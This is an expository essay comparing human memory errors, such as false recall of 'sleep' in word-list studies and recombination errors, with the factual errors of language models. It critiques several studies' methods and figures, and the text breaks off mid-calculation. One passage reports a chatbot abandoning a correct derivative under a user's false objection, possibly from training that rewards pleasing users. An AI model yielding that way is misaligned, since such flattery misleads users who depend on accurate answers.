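# Human memory errors as models for the factual errors of language models

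## How people misremember, and how a language model stores facts

People misremember in regular ways. They credit a fact to the wrong source, accept an event that someone suggested to them, merge two occasions, or remember the meaning of something but not its wording. Psychologists have studied such errors for most of a century and can explain many of them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also get facts wrong, often in fluent prose with no sign of doubt. Most researchers call these errors "hallucinations". Since 2023, some have argued that they are closer to memory errors, and that research on human memory could help explain and reduce them.

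In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead organic matter. It gave a short description, but when they asked for a citation, it invented an article and summarized it. They call this source amnesia, the condition of a person who remembers a fact but not where it came from.

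A person with source amnesia once read or heard the fact and kept some trace of the occasion, but the link between the two failed. If a language model has the same trouble, it must also have kept some trace of an occasion, and the right prompt might bring back the true source. If it never kept one, there is no source to recover, and the invented article needs another explanation. Perhaps a request for a citation only calls for text that looks like a citation, which models produce very well. Choosing between these accounts requires some knowledge of how people and models store what they learn.

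### Memory as reconstruction

*What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) reports a telephone survey of the US population in which 63% of respondents agreed that memory works like a video camera and 48% agreed that it is permanent. Psychologists have instead treated remembering as construction since Frederic Bartlett's work of 1932, and *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) sets out the steps at which that construction can go wrong.

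Suppose a colleague mentions over dinner that a bridge has closed. On this account, no single place in the brain holds a complete record of the evening. The colleague's voice, the restaurant, the fact about the bridge and the listener's reaction leave traces in different regions, and the brain has to bind them together. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, seems to do this by giving each episode its own index, a sparse pattern of activity that points to the scattered parts. Later, a cue such as the bridge's name reactivates some of the parts, and activation spreads from them to the rest.

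Recall can fail in several ways. If the binding was weak, the person remembers that the bridge has closed but not the evening they heard about it or who told them. If two dinners were so alike that they ended up with the same index, the person remembers what they had in common (the gist) but not how they differed. A vague cue can bring up parts of a different evening. The person must also judge whether what came to mind is a memory or something imagined, which psychologists call source monitoring. People who apply a lax standard will accept things they imagined as real events.

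### The seven sins

*The Seven Sins of Memory* (Schacter, 1999) sorts memory failures into seven categories. Transience, absent-mindedness and blocking are kinds of forgetting. Transience is the gradual loss of access to a memory. Absent-mindedness is a lapse of attention, either when something happens or when a person should recall it, as with a forgotten appointment. In blocking, the memory is stored but the person cannot retrieve it, as with a name on the tip of the tongue. People recall about half of such words within a minute or so.

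Misattribution, suggestibility and bias distort memories instead of losing them. In misattribution, a person remembers something but assigns it to the wrong source. In Schacter's most striking example, a rape victim identified the memory researcher Donald Thomson as her attacker, although he had been giving a live television interview at the time. She had been watching the interview just before the attack and had transferred his face to the rapist. Milder cases are common in the laboratory, where people say they read a piece of trivia in a newspaper when the experimenter told it to them. This differs a little from citing an article that nobody wrote, because a newspaper is a real kind of source. Schacter also counts it as misattribution when people mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own, or recall or recognise something that never occurred.

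In suggestibility, the false information comes from someone else, through a leading question or a comment. Schacter separates it from misattribution because people also misattribute without any prompting, though he grants that a suggestion becomes a false memory only when misattribution is also involved. In bias, present knowledge and feelings distort memories of the past. Schacter describes a 1980 experiment in which participants read about Bob, who did not want children, and his girlfriend Margie, who in one version was horrified to hear it. Some of these readers then learned that the couple had married anyway. When they later recalled the story, they added incidents that explained the marriage; one remembered that the two had agreed to adopt. Readers whose ending fit the story made no such additions. The last sin, persistence, is the intrusion of memories that a person would rather forget.

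Schacter thinks the sins are by-products of processes that make memory useful, not design flaws. He had little experimental evidence for this in 1999, but he had more by the time of *The seven sins of memory: an update* (Schacter, 2022). For example, false memories of words can help people on later tests of creative problem solving, and people who correctly infer a link between two overlapping episodes become more likely to confuse the episodes' settings.

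The errors that researchers have looked for in language models do not match these headings one to one. Source misattribution, remembering content but crediting it to the wrong origin, is the plainest form of Schacter's misattribution. Induced false memories belong to two sins, depending on how the experimenter induces them. A list of related words that leads people to "remember" an absent one produces misattribution, while a misleading question exploits suggestibility. Blending, in which parts of separate memories merge, has no heading of its own, but in his update Schacter files one case of it, the confusion of overlapping episodes, under misattribution. Gist-based recall is an explanation, not a sin. It accounts for false recognition of related words, and something like it occurs in bias, where readers keep the general sense of a story and fill in the details from their knowledge of the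 world.

### Weights and context

A language model's general knowledge sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets them. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over an enormous body of text, training thus pushes down the average of

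$$-\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t),$$

where $w_{t+1}$ is the actual next token and $w_1, \dots, w_t$ are the tokens before it.

Training on a sentence about detritivores changes a great many weights by tiny amounts. Other sentences change the same weights, so the procedure doesn't assign a fact to a particular place, and the model keeps whatever helps it predict text. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and in AI systems, describes the result as patterns from a vast body of text in compressed form. Despite this compression, models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data verbatim, though they can do so without any record of having read them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) raises this verbatim reproduction as a privacy concern.

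The context is a different kind of store. It consists of the text that the model has in front of it while answering, including the conversation so far, and in leading models it can run to more than a million tokens, enough for several novels. For each token in it the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and keeps them. To produce the next token it computes a third list, a query, compares the query with every key, and takes an average of the values in which the best matches count most:

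$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the key. This operation, called attention, runs many times in every layer of the model. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, point out that attention is a lookup by content and is mathematically equivalent to one step of a modern Hopfield network, a standard model of associative memory. Some attention components specialise in finding an earlier occurrence of the current words and copying what came next. None of this changes the weights, so *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the stored keys and values "activation memory" and the weights "parametric memory".

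Many surveys, including *AI Meets Brain*, call the context the model's working memory, but the comparison is loose. Human working memory holds a little material briefly and easily loses it when a person is distracted, whereas the context keeps every word until the text is removed. Models can still make mistakes about what is in a long context, and they have trouble combining information from distant parts of it. In these cases the model fails to find or use information that is still there, while a person whose memory has faded no longer has the information.

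Unlike people, a language model by default has no record of the episodes in which it learned facts. It may well connect a famous line with *Hamlet*, since many texts mention the two together, but that connection is general knowledge rather than a memory of an occasion. Psychologists make the same distinction in people between semantic memory, which is general knowledge, and episodic memory, which is memory for particular experiences. People also often know facts without remembering how they learned them (few adults can remember learning that Paris is the capital of France), but they once had a memory of the episode and lost it, whereas training never gives the model one. The model is better placed with text in its context, which preserves the order of its contents, and *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports something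 like episodic memory for the order of items there.

A conversation leaves no lasting change in a language model. If someone corrects a model today and opens a new conversation tomorrow, the model has the same weights and an empty context, which is why *AI Meets Brain* describes such models as natively stateless. Developers often make up for this with an external store, where a program saves notes from past conversations and later puts the relevant ones back into the context. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, finds that external stores offer the strongest support for tracking where an item came from and for deleting it, and that memory inside the model offers the weakest.

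The description in the detritivore answer came from the model's weights, which hold no record of an occasion that the model could have forgotten. The term "misattribution" would fit much more naturally if the user had pasted a real article into the conversation and the model had credited it to the wrong author, because the true source would have been in the context.

### New names for hallucination

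Berberette and colleagues object to the term "hallucination" for language models' errors because a human hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing voices, and a language model perceives nothing. They propose replacing it with six terms from psychology.

| Term | In people | In language models, on their proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Source amnesia | Recalling a fact but not its origin | Producing content without its origin, as with the invented article |
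| Availability heuristic | Judging by whatever comes easily to mind | Leaning on whatever the training data repeat, such as "she" for a nurse |
| Recency effect | Giving more weight to the latest items | Favouring recent interactions and answers that please users |
| Cognitive dissonance | Tension between conflicting beliefs | Self-contradiction that stems from conflicting training data |
| Suggestibility | Working a false suggestion into one's recollections | Working a false statement in the prompt into the answer |
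| Confabulation | Producing false memories with no intent to deceive | A confident but misleading answer |

Two terms on the list are not memory errors even in people: the availability heuristic, which is a habit of judgement, and cognitive dissonance, which concerns beliefs. Berberette and colleagues describe their use of "dissonance" as strictly metaphorical. Most of the terms are based on one or two conversations.

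The recency effect fares worst. In psychology it means that people remember the last items of a list better than those in the middle. The supporting case is that GPT-4 correctly judged 17,077 to be a prime number in March 2023 and got it wrong that June, possibly because training on users' preferences had changed it in between. There is no list in this story, and Berberette and colleagues themselves call the explanation speculation. When Cao and colleagues gave models actual lists to study, the human curve, with its advantage for the beginning and the end, did not appear at the lengths they tested. (Other researchers have found that models use information in the middle of very long texts less well, which is at least a relative of it.)

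The six terms are supposed to help people find remedies. People protect themselves from source errors by reflecting on how they came to believe something, and Berberette and colleagues would like models to imitate this. They point to methods that already reduce errors by having a model review its own answer or check the parts it is unsure of. These methods are a fair reason to look to psychology for ideas, but a weaker reason to adopt the six terms, since Berberette and colleagues acknowledge that the inventors may not have had human reflection in mind.

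Other researchers want to replace "hallucination" with a single term, "confabulation". Clinicians use the word for patients, often with brain damage, who produce false memories without meaning to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues recommended it for language models in 2023, arguing that "hallucination" implies perception, and Berberette and colleagues agree that it is the better general term. Later papers have adopted it. *ReFACT* (2025), a set of test questions about scientific errors, applies it to fluent statements that contain a subtle mistake, such as the claim that mitochondria produce glucose. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows a clinical procedure, provoked confabulation, in which someone answers a question without knowing the answer. For instance, one answer about American retirement accounts includes a made-up flat 15% tax on withdrawals, though all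 its terms are real financial vocabulary.

The word avoids suggesting that the model perceives things or lies, and "filling a gap with something plausible" describes that retirement answer well. But people use the word for different things. Berberette and colleagues apply it to a large part of all confident misinformation. In their example, ChatGPT wrongly stated that the original paper on an image-recognition system had not given a certain formula. That reply denies that information exists, which is hardly filling a gap with a story.

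*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) keeps "hallucination" as the general term for errors that a language model states without expressing doubt, and divides them into two kinds. The test is to ask the model the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and several settings for how randomly it chooses its words. If any version brings out the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", named after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. If every version brings out a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. Among the 14 methods that the paper re-examines, those for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

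In Schacter's scheme, the errors that rephrasing corrects could also be called blocking, in which stored information fails to come when wanted but comes after a different cue. The comparison breaks down in a way that matters a great deal to users, because a person with a word on the tip of the tongue is acutely aware of the problem, while the model answers as if nothing were wrong.

The test is also more lenient than it looks, because a model can pass it by guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. A model that picked dates at random would hit the right one at least once in 30 tries about 8% of the time. In 450 tries, enough to cover every combination of 30 paraphrases, three instructions and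 five settings, it would do so about 70% of the time. These figures are only rough, since models do not guess evenly over the calendar, but on a question with few possible answers a lucky guess could pass for knowledge. The ten or so paraphrases that Kim and colleagues recommend for ordinary use keep the risk low for birthdays, but not for yes-or-no questions. They note that the labels are diagnostic aids, and that adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse. Psychologists who study forgetting face the same difficulty, since no number of failed cues proves that a memory is gone.

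A more basic objection to "confabulation" is that it describes a malfunction. The patient's memory or judgement is impaired, and healthy people confabulate much less. A language model produces true and false answers by the same process, and Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objectives would lead it to generate errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. In one study of researchers' views that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication", which does not imply anything about memory. Perhaps most sensibly, Han and colleagues use the vocabulary of human memory to think about the design of AI systems but warn that this shared vocabulary is not evidence that the two kinds of memory are equivalent.

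### What a comparison has to show

Three questions can help determine whether a language model's error is a memory error in the human sense. Neither the name given to the error nor a single odd conversation is enough to tell.

Experimenters can make human memory errors more or less frequent by changing the conditions. For example, people become more likely to "recognise" an absent word as the number of related words on the list they studied goes up. A language model's error is analogous to the human one if it becomes more or less frequent under the same conditions, though this establishes a similarity only in behaviour. Making a similar mistake occasionally is not enough.

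Similar errors in people and language models may or may not have the same cause. In people, evidence about the cause comes from patients with brain damage, brain imaging, and experiments that separate one explanation from another. With a model, researchers can go further by changing the weights or the activity inside the network to see whether the answer changes.

If a remedy for human memory errors also works on a language model, that is useful whatever caused the model's errors. But it is weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem, because checking an answer against a reliable book corrects almost every kind of error.

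Berberette and colleagues' example of suggestibility shows that a chatbot and a human witness can make similar errors under similar conditions but for different reasons. They asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for twice the derivative of 3x², and it gave the right answer with its working. They then asked whether this was a mistake and offered a bad reason for thinking so. Bard withdrew the answer and gave a wrong one, with wrong working. Witnesses can be misled in a similar way. In a well-known experiment, people saw slides of a car at a stop sign. Those who then heard a question that mentioned a yield sign later reported a yield sign more often than those who had not heard the question. But the witnesses no longer had the slides in front of them, and the usual explanation is that they confused what they had seen with what the questioner had mentioned. Bard's correct working was still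 in its context, word for word, when it produced the wrong answer.

Berberette and colleagues instead suspect that the error comes from training that rewards answers that please the user. People also give in to questioners, and psychologists distinguish those who only accept a suggestion from those who come to remember the suggested event. If a model defers to the user, a firmer objection should change more of its answers, even when the text clearly marks who wrote what. If it confuses the user's words with its own working, clear marking alone should prevent the error.

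## False memory for words that were never on the list

A questioner had suggested the yield sign to the witnesses who reported it. People also form false memories without any suggestion, and psychologists often produce these with a word list. An experimenter reads out *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired*, *dream* and other words related to sleep, but never the word *sleep*. A few minutes later, many listeners say they heard it, and a good number are certain. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure and the procedure the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) paradigm.

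Researchers can easily run the procedure on a language model by putting the list in the prompt and then asking which words were on it. Several groups have done so since 2025, and another has tried it on embeddings, the numerical representations that many AI systems use to search text by meaning.

### The "sleep" list

In 1959 James Deese published a study of the words that people wrongly add when they recall a list. For each of 36 target words, he made a list of the 12 words that people most often say when they hear the target. The list for *needle* included *thread*, *pin*, *sewing* and *haystack*. Some lists reliably led people to "recall" the target and others did not. This depended on whether the words on the list made people think of the target. Deese measured this reverse association in a separate group of people, and it correlated at 0.87 with how often the target turned up in recall.

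When Roediger and McDermott took up Deese's method in *Creating False Memories* (1995), they could find only 14 citations of his paper since 1969. They read six of his most effective lists to 36 students at Rice University, at one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled a real word from the middle of a list. All other wrong words combined appeared on only 14% of lists, so the students were not adding words freely.

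The students then rated a mixture of old and new words on a scale from "sure" that a word was new to "sure" that it was old. They judged 86% of the studied words to be old (the hit rate) but only 2% of unrelated new words (the false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rate was 21% for new words weakly related to a list and 84% for critical lures, almost the same as the hit rate. The students were sure that 58% of the critical lures were old.

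A second experiment used 24 lists of 15 words, and false recall rose to 55%. The students recalled some lists straight away, did arithmetic after others, and never heard the rest. On the later recognition test, they accepted 81% of the lures (the missing words) and 79% of the real words from lists they had recalled. For lists followed by arithmetic, they accepted 72% of the lures and 65% of the real words. They accepted only 16% of the lures for lists they had not heard, which rules out the explanation that words like *sleep* simply attract the answer "old".

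Roediger and McDermott also asked the students whether they could relive the moment of hearing a word (recollection) or only knew that it had been on the list (familiarity). For lists they had already recalled, the students said they could relive hearing the lure about as often as they did for words they had actually heard.

The size of the illusion depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists, all written to produce the effect. The most effective lists produced the false memory in 60% or more of subjects, and others did so in far fewer. An experiment with only a handful of lists may therefore find a large or small effect depending on which lists it uses.

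### Why people remember "sleep"

One of psychologists' two main explanations is fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna. It holds that people store two traces of an experience in parallel. A verbatim trace preserves its exact form, here the particular words and how they sounded. A gist trace preserves its meaning, here that the words were about going to bed. *Sleep* fits the gist as well as any word on the list, and perhaps better, so a person needs the verbatim trace to reject it.

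Verbatim traces fade faster than gist, so the theory predicts that false memories will outlast true ones, and experiments with delays of days have found that they often do. More surprisingly, the theory also correctly predicts that young children have fewer false memories of this kind than adults, because they are worse at connecting the meanings of a string of words.

Activation-monitoring theory, which Roediger, McDermott and their colleagues favour, holds that hearing a word such as *bed* slightly activates associated words in the mind. When fifteen words in a row all activate *sleep*, it becomes very active, and the listener may even think of it. At the test the word seems prominent, and the listener has to judge whether the experimenter said it or they thought of it themselves. Psychologists call this kind of source monitoring reality monitoring, and people often get it wrong. The theory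 directly explains Deese's correlation, because the lists with the strongest associations from their words to the target should activate it most.

Activation also explains false memories from lists of words that share a sound instead of a meaning. People who hear *hat*, *bat*, *cap* and similar words often remember *cat*, though the list has no gist in the ordinary sense. False memories that last for days are harder to explain this way, since activation should fade quickly. Defenders of the account can answer that people remember thinking of the word during the list and mistake that for hearing it.

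Neither theory predicts a false memory in someone who can look at the list, and for language models this agreement matters more than the dispute. In fuzzy-trace theory, such a person has a perfect verbatim record and does not need the gist. In activation-monitoring theory, *sleep* may still come to mind, but the person can check at a glance whether it came from the list.

### Models with the list in view

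In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues compare language models with people on standard tests of working memory and mental control. A 2025 version of the study also included a DRM test of six open models, a small and a large one each from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2 families. The larger models rejected nearly all the lures, and Gemma 2 9B rejected 79.8%. Qwen2 7B did badly on the lures but also on the control words, so it was probably not doing the task properly, and its errors on the lures are no evidence of false memory.

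The DRM test by Cao and colleagues is closer to the 1995 design. Their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, received 120 words from eight of the original lists and then judged 48 words, of which 24 were old. The new words included the lures of the eight studied lists and 16 words from four lists the model had not seen. In one condition, arithmetic problems came between the lists and the test.

GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, with or without the arithmetic. It also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the other new words. Cao and colleagues call this "highly consistent with the DRM effect observed in humans" and list false memory as one of the ways models resemble people.

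Like people, the model accepted lures more often than other new words, but little else matches the human results. It accepted 11.4% of the eight lures in a test, which is slightly less than one per test, and 5.3% of the 16 other new words, which is about the same number. A single list could produce the whole effect, since a model that always accepted that list's lure and always rejected the other seven would score 12.5%.

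Psychologists have a measure for how well someone tells old items from new ones, apart from any general leaning towards "yes". It is called d′ (d-prime):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell studied words from lures. The students who did arithmetic in 1995 had a d′ of about −0.2, so they could not tell them apart. GPT-4.1 almost always could, with a d′ of about 3.2. That value counts its perfect score on 24 studied words as 23.5, because the formula has no value for 100%.

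Cao and colleagues also tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and report that both rejected every lure, showing no DRM false recognition. Their general claim that language models, like people, are susceptible therefore rests on one model out of three. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the small models may also be due to chance. Each small model had a single run per condition, and a model that accepted lures at GPT-4.1's rate would accept none out of eight about 38% of the time.

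The GPT-4.1 result is also hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to act as a participant in a memory experiment. Language models are good at playing roles, and textbooks and websites often describe what participants do in this experiment. The model might have accepted a few lures by mistake, or because it was imitating a participant.

Other tests have found no false recognition at all. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, gave the lists to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and it accepted none of the lures. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an AI agent whose text memory went through ten nights of rewriting, sometimes with deliberate corruption. Even without corruption, the agent answered only 59% to 89% of questions about earlier material correctly, but it never said, in any condition, that the DRM lure had been on the list. It also recalled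 93% to 100% of a separate ordered list, so its notes had very likely kept the words on the DRM list too, and it could look them up.

Barman and colleagues report that the lures were indistinguishable from studied words inside Qwen2.5-7B, and that the model avoided the error by checking the list. They therefore do not conclude that it is free of the human weakness. Their account would fit activation-monitoring theory rather well, since the lure is active but monitoring is easy. But "indistinguishable" must be too strong. The model computes its answer from its internal states and the answer was correct, so those states must contain something that separates *sleep* from the words on the list, even if comparing them by similarity does not reveal it.

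Models that store their context both as keys and values and as a compressed running summary provide better evidence for a hidden weakness. They accept *sleep* much more often when they can use only the summary, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026).

### Similarity as a memory

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Programs usually compare two embeddings $x$ and $y$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

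$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used this as a very simple memory. They turned the words of all 24 lists from 1995 into embeddings with an off-the-shelf model called BGE-large, and counted a test word as "old" if its similarity to the stored words reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82 the system accepted 58.3% of the critical lures and no unrelated words. They set this beside a human rate of about 55% and concluded that false memories of this kind come from the geometry of meaning, in brains as well as machines.

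The 55% is a recall rate, the share of lures that students in the second experiment wrote down unprompted. On the recognition test, where they judged given words old or new, they accepted between 72% and 84% of the lures, depending on the condition. The gap is therefore at least about 14 percentage points, not the 3.3 that Barman and colleagues give. Even a 3.3-point gap would mean little with 24 lists, since 58.3% is 14 lures out of 24 and one lure more or less changes the rate by about 4 points.

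The match also depends on the threshold. Barman and colleagues chose a value at which no unrelated word passed, rather than one that fit the human data. This is a sensible rule, but a different set of unrelated words could have given a different value, and the lures score very close to the threshold. Of the four lists for which the paper prints scores, the lure for *sleep* passed at 0.821, while the one for *rough* failed at 0.819. The lures for *needle* and *sweet* scored 0.830 and 0.835, so a threshold of 0.84 would reject all four.

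It would do so with no drawback, because every studied word scored 1.000. The system compares a studied word with its own stored copy, so the match is exact.

| | Studied words accepted | Critical lures accepted | Unrelated new words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first 1995 experiment | 86% | 84% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 (Cao and colleagues) | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3%* |
| Embeddings at 0.82 (Barman and colleagues) | 100% | 58.3% | 0% |

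*Words from lists that the model had not studied.

No threshold would have separated the students' false memories from their true ones, because they were nearly as confident about the lures as about the real words. A model of the students would need imperfect stored copies, so that real words also scored below 1 and overlapped with the lures. Barman and colleagues add such noise in their simulations of forgetting but not in their DRM test. They present its absence there as a strength, since the effect needs no special assumptions. But the test assumes that memory stores exact copies, which is a strong assumption and not true of people.

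*The Price of Meaning*, the follow-up paper, reports the same 58.3% for the same embedding model, but at a threshold of 0.864. The first paper's lure scores for *sleep*, *needle* and *sweet* are all below that threshold, so the scores must have changed between the two papers, perhaps because the words went into the model in a different form. A second system in the follow-up, with a different embedding model and a threshold of 0.82, accepted only 20.8% of the lures. *Sleep* really is similar to its list, which is unsurprising, but the agreement between 58.3% and a human percentage looks like a coincidence.

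The follow-up also contains a proof that false recall of this kind is unavoidable for a large class of memory systems. Suppose that a system scores each item $x$ against one query $w$ of length 1, by $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and returns whatever scores above a threshold $\tau$. Suppose that every word on the list clears the threshold by at least $m$, and that the lure $c$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of some weighted average of the list words. The score of an average is the average of the scores, so

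$$f(c) \ge \tau + m - \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is smaller than $m$, the lure also passes. If $\delta$ is zero, any threshold that lets through every word on the list also lets through the lure.

The proof is correct, but it applies to a single query that must retrieve all the words at once, such as "words about bedtime". In the recognition test, each test word is its own query, and a studied word matches its exact copy. A threshold of 0.84 could therefore separate the printed lures from the studied words without contradicting the proof.

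Many AI systems do search by topic, though. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program embeds a user's question, finds the stored passages with the most similar embeddings and puts them into the language model's context. The search returns only stored passages, so it cannot return *sleep* if nobody stored it, but it can return a passage that closely resembles the right one. If a customer asks about a refund for a March order and the database has no record of one, the search will still return the closest match, perhaps a note about a refund in April. A high similarity score shows that the note is on the right subject, but the system may treat it as proof that the note is the right one.

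The risk is greatest when a program uses only the similarity score to decide whether something is new. Some systems save money by storing answers and reusing them when a new question is similar enough to an old one. "How do I cancel my order?" and "How do I change my order?" are close in meaning but need different answers.

Searching by keyword avoids the problem, but it easily misses passages that make the same point in other words. The keyword system in *The Price of Meaning* accepted no lures, but its results agreed with those of similarity search on only 15.5% of queries. Barman and colleagues argue that every way of avoiding the problem has a similar drawback. For models that read the stored items in their context, they cite Qwen2.5-7B, which was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 competing items and close to useless with more than 200. That is one small model, and the leading ones cope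 with far longer contexts. For most purposes, it should work well to find candidates by similarity search and then either check names and dates exactly or have a language model read the passages before it answers. Barman and colleagues accept that such checks can reduce the errors while keeping much of the benefit of searching by meaning.

### What a fair test would need

Unlike human working memory, a language model's context keeps whatever goes into it. The six models that de Langis and colleagues tested could repeat 50 digits almost without error, while people manage about seven.

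The same applies to a word list. Students who do arithmetic after studying a list cannot rehearse the words, so they forget some of them. For GPT-4.1, the arithmetic only lengthens a context that still contains every word, so it is unsurprising that the delay did not change its hit rate. These experiments are closer to giving a student the list on paper and asking whether *sleep* is on it, which very few students would get wrong. A low rate of accepted lures therefore does not show that language models are immune to false memory, and the few lures they accept look more like reading errors.

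In a fair test, the model has to answer without seeing the list. One method is to train the lists into its weights and then question it in an empty context. The model would learn, for example, that list 7 contained *bed*, *rest* and *tired*, and would later have to say whether list 7 contained *sleep*. This still differs from the human experiment, because training usually takes many repetitions and the students heard each word once. Each lure would also need testing in a copy of the model that had not learned its list, just as Roediger and McDermott tested lures from lists their students had not heard. Otherwise, a model might say "yes" to *sleep* for any list it knew only to be about bedtime.

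The test should be hard enough for the model to miss some of the real words. With a hit rate of 100%, the model plainly has an exact record of the list, and both theories of the human error predict little false recognition. The test also needs many new lists. The "sleep" list is among the best-known examples in psychology, and a model may well have learned from its training data that *sleep* is the word people falsely remember. The instructions should not ask the model to imitate a human participant.

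Researchers could also compare the probabilities that a model gives to "old" and "new". Cao and colleagues did this in another experiment, on facts recombined from studied ones, and detected shifts that the answers alone would not have shown. In a DRM test, the same measure could show whether a list about bedtime raises the probability of "old" for *sleep* even when the model rejects the word.

The most informative result would be errors that varied, as people's do, with the length of the list and how strongly its words are associated with the missing word, even if the model made far fewer errors than people overall. Lists of words that only sound alike would then help identify the cause, since a model that stored only the gist of a list should have no particular tendency to add *cat* to *hat*, *bat* and *cap*.

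## Facts recombined from similar facts

Some false memories consist entirely of things a person did see or hear, wrongly put together, unlike the false memory of the word *sleep*, which nobody read out. Someone who meets a Mr Gillcrest and a Mr Rosemond on the same day may later address one of them as Mr Rosecrest. This is a conjunction error, in which someone accepts as familiar a new item built from parts of items seen separately. *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) gives this example and reports experiments that produced such errors in the laboratory.

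### Old parts, new combinations

In the first experiment, 48 students spent about 20 minutes memorising 24 two-syllable nonsense words. After a 15-minute distraction, they had to circle the studied words on a sheet of 18. Six were studied words, six joined syllables from two different studied words, and six joined one studied syllable to a new one. The students circled 93% of the studied words and 33% of the recombined ones. They circled recombined words slightly more than three times as often as words with only one studied syllable.

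Another 24 students took the same test after a warning that some words would combine studied syllables in new ways. They accepted fewer recombined words (19%) but also fewer old ones (84%). With the recombined words as the new items, d′ is about 1.9 for both groups. The warning made the students more cautious but no better at telling old words from recombined ones.

People also make this error when they have to produce the answer themselves. Reinitz and colleagues had 24 students learn 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and then write down all they could remember. Thirteen of them combined nouns from two different sentences at least once. The students combined a studied noun with one that had not been on the list only three times in total.

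The last experiment used line drawings of faces to test whether people accept recombined items simply because more of their parts feel familiar. Students accepted 13% of entirely new faces, 19% of faces with one studied half, 52% of faces that joined the hair and mouth of one studied face to the eyes and nose of another, and 71% of faces they had studied. One familiar half raised acceptance by 6 percentage points and the second raised it by another 33, which is hard to explain if each half simply adds some familiarity. Reinitz and colleagues conclude that people store the parts of an item somewhat independently and sometimes join the wrong ones when they remember.

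Later work gave familiarity a larger role. In *Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures*, people who had to answer quickly accepted more recombined words, and fewer studied ones, than people with more time. This fits an account in which recognition involves two processes, familiarity and recollection. Someone may be inclined to accept *blackbird* because both halves are familiar, then reject it after recollecting that the studied words were *blackmail* and *jailbird*. Recollection takes longer, so hurried people have to rely on familiarity.

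### One object in twenty places

People also find it harder to remember which parts of a memory go together when one of the parts belongs to many memories. If people learn that the lawyer is in the park, in the church and in the bank, they take longer to confirm any one of these facts than if they had learned only one fact about the lawyer. John Anderson described this fan effect in 1974. The fan of a concept is the number of studied facts that involve it.

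A larger fan often leads people to make more mistakes too, though not always of the same kind. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, raising the fan from 1 to 2 lowered the hit rate from 98% to 90% and raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to 7%. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, the false-alarm rate rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, but the hit rate did not consistently decline.

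Cao and colleagues, who tested GPT-4.1 on the word lists, compared these human results with a much larger fan experiment on the same model. They invented names for objects and locations so that the model could not rely on its training data. Each of seven fan levels (1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20) had its own 20 objects and 20 locations. At fan 20, each object was listed in 20 different locations. The model read all 980 facts in random order, then judged 1,960 pairs, half of them studied and half of them recombinations of studied names. Cao and colleagues ran the procedure five times with new names.

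| GPT-4.1 | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs judged old (hits) | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Recombined pairs judged old (false alarms) | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Mean evidence for "old", studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean evidence for "old", recombined pairs | −4.7 | 0 |

These rates give, for fan 1 and fan 20 in turn,

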